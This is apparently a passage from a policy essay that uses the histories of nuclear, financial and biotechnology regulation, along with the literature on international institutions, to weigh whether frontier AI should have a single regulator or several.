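At first, inspectors travelled to the reactors from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. A trial that began in 1974 stationed inspectors near the reactors instead, and the NRC adopted the idea in 1977. It was still recruiting these resident inspectors when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That September it had 40 in place instead of the planned 49, partly because the accident had occupied so many of its staff. *NRC's First-line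 Nuclear Defenders*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that every operating plant had a resident inspector by 1981.

Every US nuclear plant now has at least two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), who read the operators' logs, watch repairs and listen to employees' concerns. The NRC needs only about 150 of these inspectors to cover all the plants. It moves them after seven years at most and discourages them from attending social events with plant staff, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

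Three Mile Island was already overseen by a single specialised regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had warning of the problem behind the accident. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had misread the problem and cut back the emergency cooling water. At Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators made the same mistake. The presidential commission on the accident found that the NRC and the reactor's manufacturer both knew about the Davis-Besse incident, but neither made sure that operators at other plants learned from it.

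AI developers had a similar problem in 2026, when a fault in one contractor's test environments affected several of them. A central body that received every incident report could have warned the other developers, but only if somebody there had noticed what the reports had in common.

On-site inspectors don't guarantee success either. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection that would have found the damage earlier. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

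### Did the regulator stop new reactors?

Opponents of licensing often blame the NRC for the collapse of American reactor building. President Trump made this argument in an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). Between 1954 and 1978 the country authorised 133 reactors that were later completed. Of those authorised since, only two had entered commercial operation by the time of the order. The order blames slow reviews, hourly fees, and safety models that treat even tiny doses of radiation as harmful.

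These numbers don't establish why construction fell. American utilities had started cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, as electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected and borrowing became expensive. *Certified Safe* supports strict regulation and accepts that such regulation held back nuclear power, but notes that stagnant electricity generation may also be to blame.

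Construction costs also rose for reasons other than safety rules. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. It attributed only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings to safety regulation. Regulation may also have caused some of the soft costs, so the study does not show that the NRC was blameless.

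The NRC took about four years to review the two newest US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and licensed them in 2012. The builders took another 11 and 12 years to bring them into service. Even a much faster review would have saved only a small part of that time, though the NRC's rules may also have slowed construction. Regulation probably did some of the damage, but nobody has shown that it did most.

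None of this is really an argument against a single regulator. The executive order keeps the NRC and requires it to consider the benefits of nuclear power as well as the risks. It also orders staff cuts and sets an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor, which would be far too long for AI.

The NRC is now rewriting most of its rules. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The changes to licensing and oversight would cover existing plants as well as new ones (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). According to a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents are under revision. The letter asks whether the commission has worked out how the changes together would affect safety.

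The GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September, found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff in two years, mostly through voluntary retirement. In 2024 Congress gave the NRC new powers to hire directly and pay more, but by July 2026 it had used them only to give performance bonuses to 18 people. An AI regulator would probably start losing staff sooner, because they could earn much more in the industry.

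Like frontier AI, nuclear power has few operators and the potential for rare, severe accidents. But a reactor stays in one place, changes slowly, and can't be copied by stealing a file. Much of the evidence an AI inspector would need is in training records and logs of what models have done, so access to the company's computers would matter more than an office in its building.

### Finance before 2008

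The United States entered the financial crisis with several regulators for banks and savings institutions, others for shares and futures, and state regulators for insurance. This division left gaps in the oversight of the insurer AIG. An AIG subsidiary had promised to cover other firms' losses on huge amounts of mortgage-related debt. State regulators oversaw AIG's insurance companies, while the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator of savings institutions, was responsible for the whole group because AIG owned a savings bank. A law passed in 2000 had kept the regulators of shares and futures out of most of the market for these promises. When AIG could no longer meet its promises in September 2008, the government rescued it, eventually committing about $182 billion.

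AIG's position was in some ways like the Californian AI developer's. Each regulator could see the part of the business in its own field, but none with enough expertise was watching the activity that put everyone else at risk.

Having several regulators also let companies choose among them. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status, which moved it from the regulator of national banks to the Office of Thrift Supervision. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Countrywide had expected gentler treatment there. The office relied on fees from the firms it supervised, so it had a reason to attract large firms.

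The five largest investment banks had volunteered for supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2008 Bear Stearns had to be sold in a hurry and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme that September, saying it had been flawed from the start because the banks could opt out. AISI's agreements with developers have the same weakness, although AISI has never claimed to supervise them.

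In 2010 Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, in which the heads of the financial regulators watch for dangers to the whole system. The Treasury secretary chairs it. The council can place a large company that isn't a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. It did this to four companies, including AIG, but by late 2018 none of them was still under this supervision. The insurer MetLife won in court, and the council released the other three. The release of GE Capital was partly a success for the council, because the company had become less dangerous by selling most of its businesses.

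A similar council for AI could let sector regulators identify a developer whose model had become important to all of them, but they would then need a regulator able to supervise that developer. The financial council could call on the Federal Reserve, which already had experienced supervisors, whereas Britain has no regulator with comparable powers over AI developers.

### Britain's single regulator

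Britain, by contrast, began merging most of its financial regulators in 1997 into the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which oversaw banks, insurers, investment firms and markets. In September 2007 savers queued to take their money out of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that had relied on short-term borrowing and could no longer get it. The FSA's review found that its supervision of the bank had been unacceptably poor, with too few staff and too little checking by managers. A year later the government had to rescue the Royal Bank of Scotland, eventually putting in about £45 billion.

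The *Turner Review* (2009), by the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, admitted that the authority had paid too much attention to how firms treated their customers and too little to whether the banks were sound. It had also looked at firms one by one and missed the danger building up across the system. Politicians had not encouraged it to be tougher. In 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that respectable businesses saw the FSA as a serious hindrance.

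In 2013 Parliament split the FSA. The Bank of England took over supervision of the soundness of banks and large insurers, a new Financial Conduct Authority took over supervision of the treatment of customers and the conduct of markets, and a committee at the Bank became responsible for the financial system as a whole. This arrangement divides regulators mainly by the kind of harm they address, unlike the American system, which had divided them largely by the kind of company.

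The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a regulator for all AI, but such a regulator could repeat the FSA's mistake. It would receive thousands of complaints about unfair decisions and hardly any about models that might help someone start an epidemic, so its staff and ministers would concentrate on unfair decisions. A separate team for public-safety risks, with its own budget and a duty to report to Parliament, would reduce that danger. A regulator that covered only frontier developers would mostly avoid it.

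### What the comparison shows

These two countries offer the best available test of regulatory structure alone, because they had similar markets and faced the same crisis but had chosen very different arrangements. Both arrangements failed, so merging regulators is not enough to prevent a disaster.

But the test is far from perfect. The British system was less unified than it looked, since the FSA shared responsibility for handling crises with the Bank of England and the Treasury. Officials in both countries also believed that markets would mostly correct themselves, and a regulator with that belief will miss dangers under any structure. Much of Britain's trouble came from the American mortgage market, which the FSA did not regulate.

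The structures did affect how each country failed. Dividing supervision among American agencies left gaps around AIG and let Countrywide choose its regulator. A single regulator would have removed that choice and had a better view of AIG, though it might still have ignored what it saw. Britain neglected bank safety partly because it gave one authority so many aims. In AI, dividing the work could leave a developer that no sector regulator fully sees, while a central regulator could miss the same developer because it is too busy with everyday complaints.

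Regulators can also have good information and fail to act on it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors. The Fed's review the following month found that the supervisors had identified many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. So a central AI regulator would need clear deadlines for developers to respond to its warnings, and senior officials who would back an inspector's unwelcome finding.

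Finance is a poor comparison for AI in some other ways. Supervisors can require a bank to keep more capital, which absorbs losses from mistakes that nobody predicted. AI regulators have no similar general-purpose safeguard. A government can also lend to a failing bank, but it could not undo the theft of an AI model with money.

### Biotechnology

Biotechnology is the closest precedent for leaving a general-purpose technology to existing regulators. By the 1980s scientists could move genes between species, and companies wanted to use this in medicines, crops, pesticides and industrial microbes. Some people feared that altered organisms would spread in the wild. The Reagan administration decided in its June 1986 Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology that existing laws would mostly be enough. The FDA would oversee medicines and food, the Department of Agriculture would deal with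 risks to plants and livestock, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would oversee pesticides and some microbes. The agencies were to judge a product by its characteristics and use, regardless of how it was made.

A large industry grew up under this arrangement without a known public health disaster. In 2016 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the genetically engineered crops on sale were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. That is a good result for sector oversight, although the crops might have been just as safe under a single regulator.

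Gaps in oversight appeared where one agency's responsibility ended. In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, a maize that made its own insecticide, for animal feed but not for people, because the agency couldn't rule out allergic reactions. Two years later campaigners found it in taco shells. Companies recalled about 300 products, though tests found no evidence that StarLink had caused the allergic reactions people reported. The EPA's approval had depended on farmers, grain dealers and millers keeping the maize apart, and nobody checked adequately that they did. An AI regulator that allowed a model only for approved laboratories would similarly depend on those laboratories to keep it from other users.

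Old laws also fitted new products oddly. The Department of Agriculture relied largely on its power over plant pests to regulate engineered crops. Early genetic engineers often used a plant pest, a soil bacterium, to carry new genes into a crop, which brought the crop under the department's rules. Companies that used a gene gun or gene editing could avoid those rules, even if the finished plant was much the same. The technique could therefore decide whether the department had any power over a crop, although the official principle was to ignore the technique.

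A product could also change regulators after years of review. The FDA had been reviewing mosquitoes that the British company Oxitec had modified to shrink the population of a disease-spreading species. In 2017 the government moved responsibility for them to the EPA, on the view that an insect meant to reduce an insect population is a kind of pesticide. Oxitec then had to satisfy the EPA, and it did not release the mosquitoes in the United States until 2021.

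The government has revised the framework several times, clarifying the agencies' discretion over releases into the environment in 1992 and explaining their roles again in 2017. The Department of Agriculture rewrote its plant rules in 2020, but a federal court struck them down in December 2024, which restored the older rules. After 40 years, companies still can't always tell in advance which agency will want to review a new product.

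The framework was only part of biotechnology regulation. Researchers who worked with altered DNA had followed federal safety guidelines since 1976, but these bound only institutions that received certain federal funds. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress required laboratories to register before they could keep certain dangerous pathogens, under a scheme run by the health and agriculture departments. The United States therefore left most products to three sector agencies and put its most dangerous materials under separate, stricter controls, without creating a new agency. This supports dividing the work of AI regulation and suggests that a government could give oversight of frontier AI to existing bodies.

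Living things and AI models can both multiply after release, so an authority can't easily recall either. But a frontier model has more varied uses than an altered crop, since the same copy can help both a farmer and a hacker.

### International bodies

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew more general lessons from the history of treaties and international organisations in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They found that a central body tends to have more influence, avoids duplicated work and can stop rules from contradicting each other. For example, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to switch to chemicals called HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this conflict with climate goals.

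Cihon and colleagues also thought that a central body could be slow to create and brittle afterwards. It gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, all the work that depends on it may fail too. A bad institution can also block the creation of a better one, which they call "a fate worse than fragmentation". But spreading authority doesn't always keep powerful companies in check, because these companies can afford to send people to every meeting and smaller groups can't.

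Their subject is cooperation between countries, and some of the difficulties they describe are much smaller within one country. A treaty with strict rules may attract few members, but a developer that sells in Britain must follow British law. Burnham's plan for global principles would face the same trade-off between strictness and membership, because the countries with the leading developers could refuse strict principles.

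National regulators can also be brittle. The three authors suggest giving institutions expiry dates, renegotiating their terms at intervals and adding new responsibilities in stages. A national law could do the same by giving a frontier regulator a few powers now and requiring the legislature to review them after three years. The authors also want somebody to monitor whether existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps without being told to. Britain could monitor its 19 regulators in the same way, and on the evidence so far they would do badly at filling gaps.

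### Structure, powers and resources

"Structure is not a panacea", Cihon and colleagues write, and the national cases bear them out. Some of the failures described above happened under one regulator and some under several:

| Failure | Who had responsibility | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous throat medicine, 1937 | One agency | The power to demand proof of safety before sale |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | One agency | Action on an earlier warning |
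| StarLink maize, 2000 | Several agencies | Checks that the maize stayed out of food |
| Northern Rock, 2007 | Mainly one agency | Staff and attention to the bank's soundness |
| AIG, 2008 | Several agencies | A capable regulator for the dangerous business |

Divided responsibility was a major cause of the problems with AIG and StarLink. The other cases had different causes. The FDA lacked legal power in 1937, the NRC had the power in 1979 but did not use what it knew, and the FSA had plenty of power over Northern Rock but had assigned too few people to it. A single regulator for frontier AI would help with gaps in oversight like the one at AIG, but would do little about the other weaknesses unless the law also provided suitable powers and enough skilled staff.

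Reforms that closed a gap usually gave someone a clear duty that nobody had properly held before. The 1938 law made drug companies show that their products were safe. Britain made a committee responsible for dangers to the whole financial system, and the United States set up a registration scheme for dangerous pathogens. Today no American or British body has an equivalent legal duty to oversee how developers test and use frontier models internally.

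Four cases can't support a firm rule, especially when people choose them partly because they are famous. Disasters lead to inquiries and official histories, but a regulator that prevents one may leave almost no evidence that it did. The examples are also mostly American, and other countries would add complications. Australia had already divided its financial regulators by type of harm and came through 2008 without a major bank failure, but it also had a strong economy and heavy Chinese demand for its minerals.

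Legislators often strengthened regulators just after a disaster, when companies were also becoming more careful and the public was paying more attention, so it is hard to say how much the new law contributed to any later improvement. These regulators had years to learn from their mistakes while drugs, reactors and crops changed fairly slowly. A frontier AI regulator might have to learn from one generation of models while developers were already training the next.
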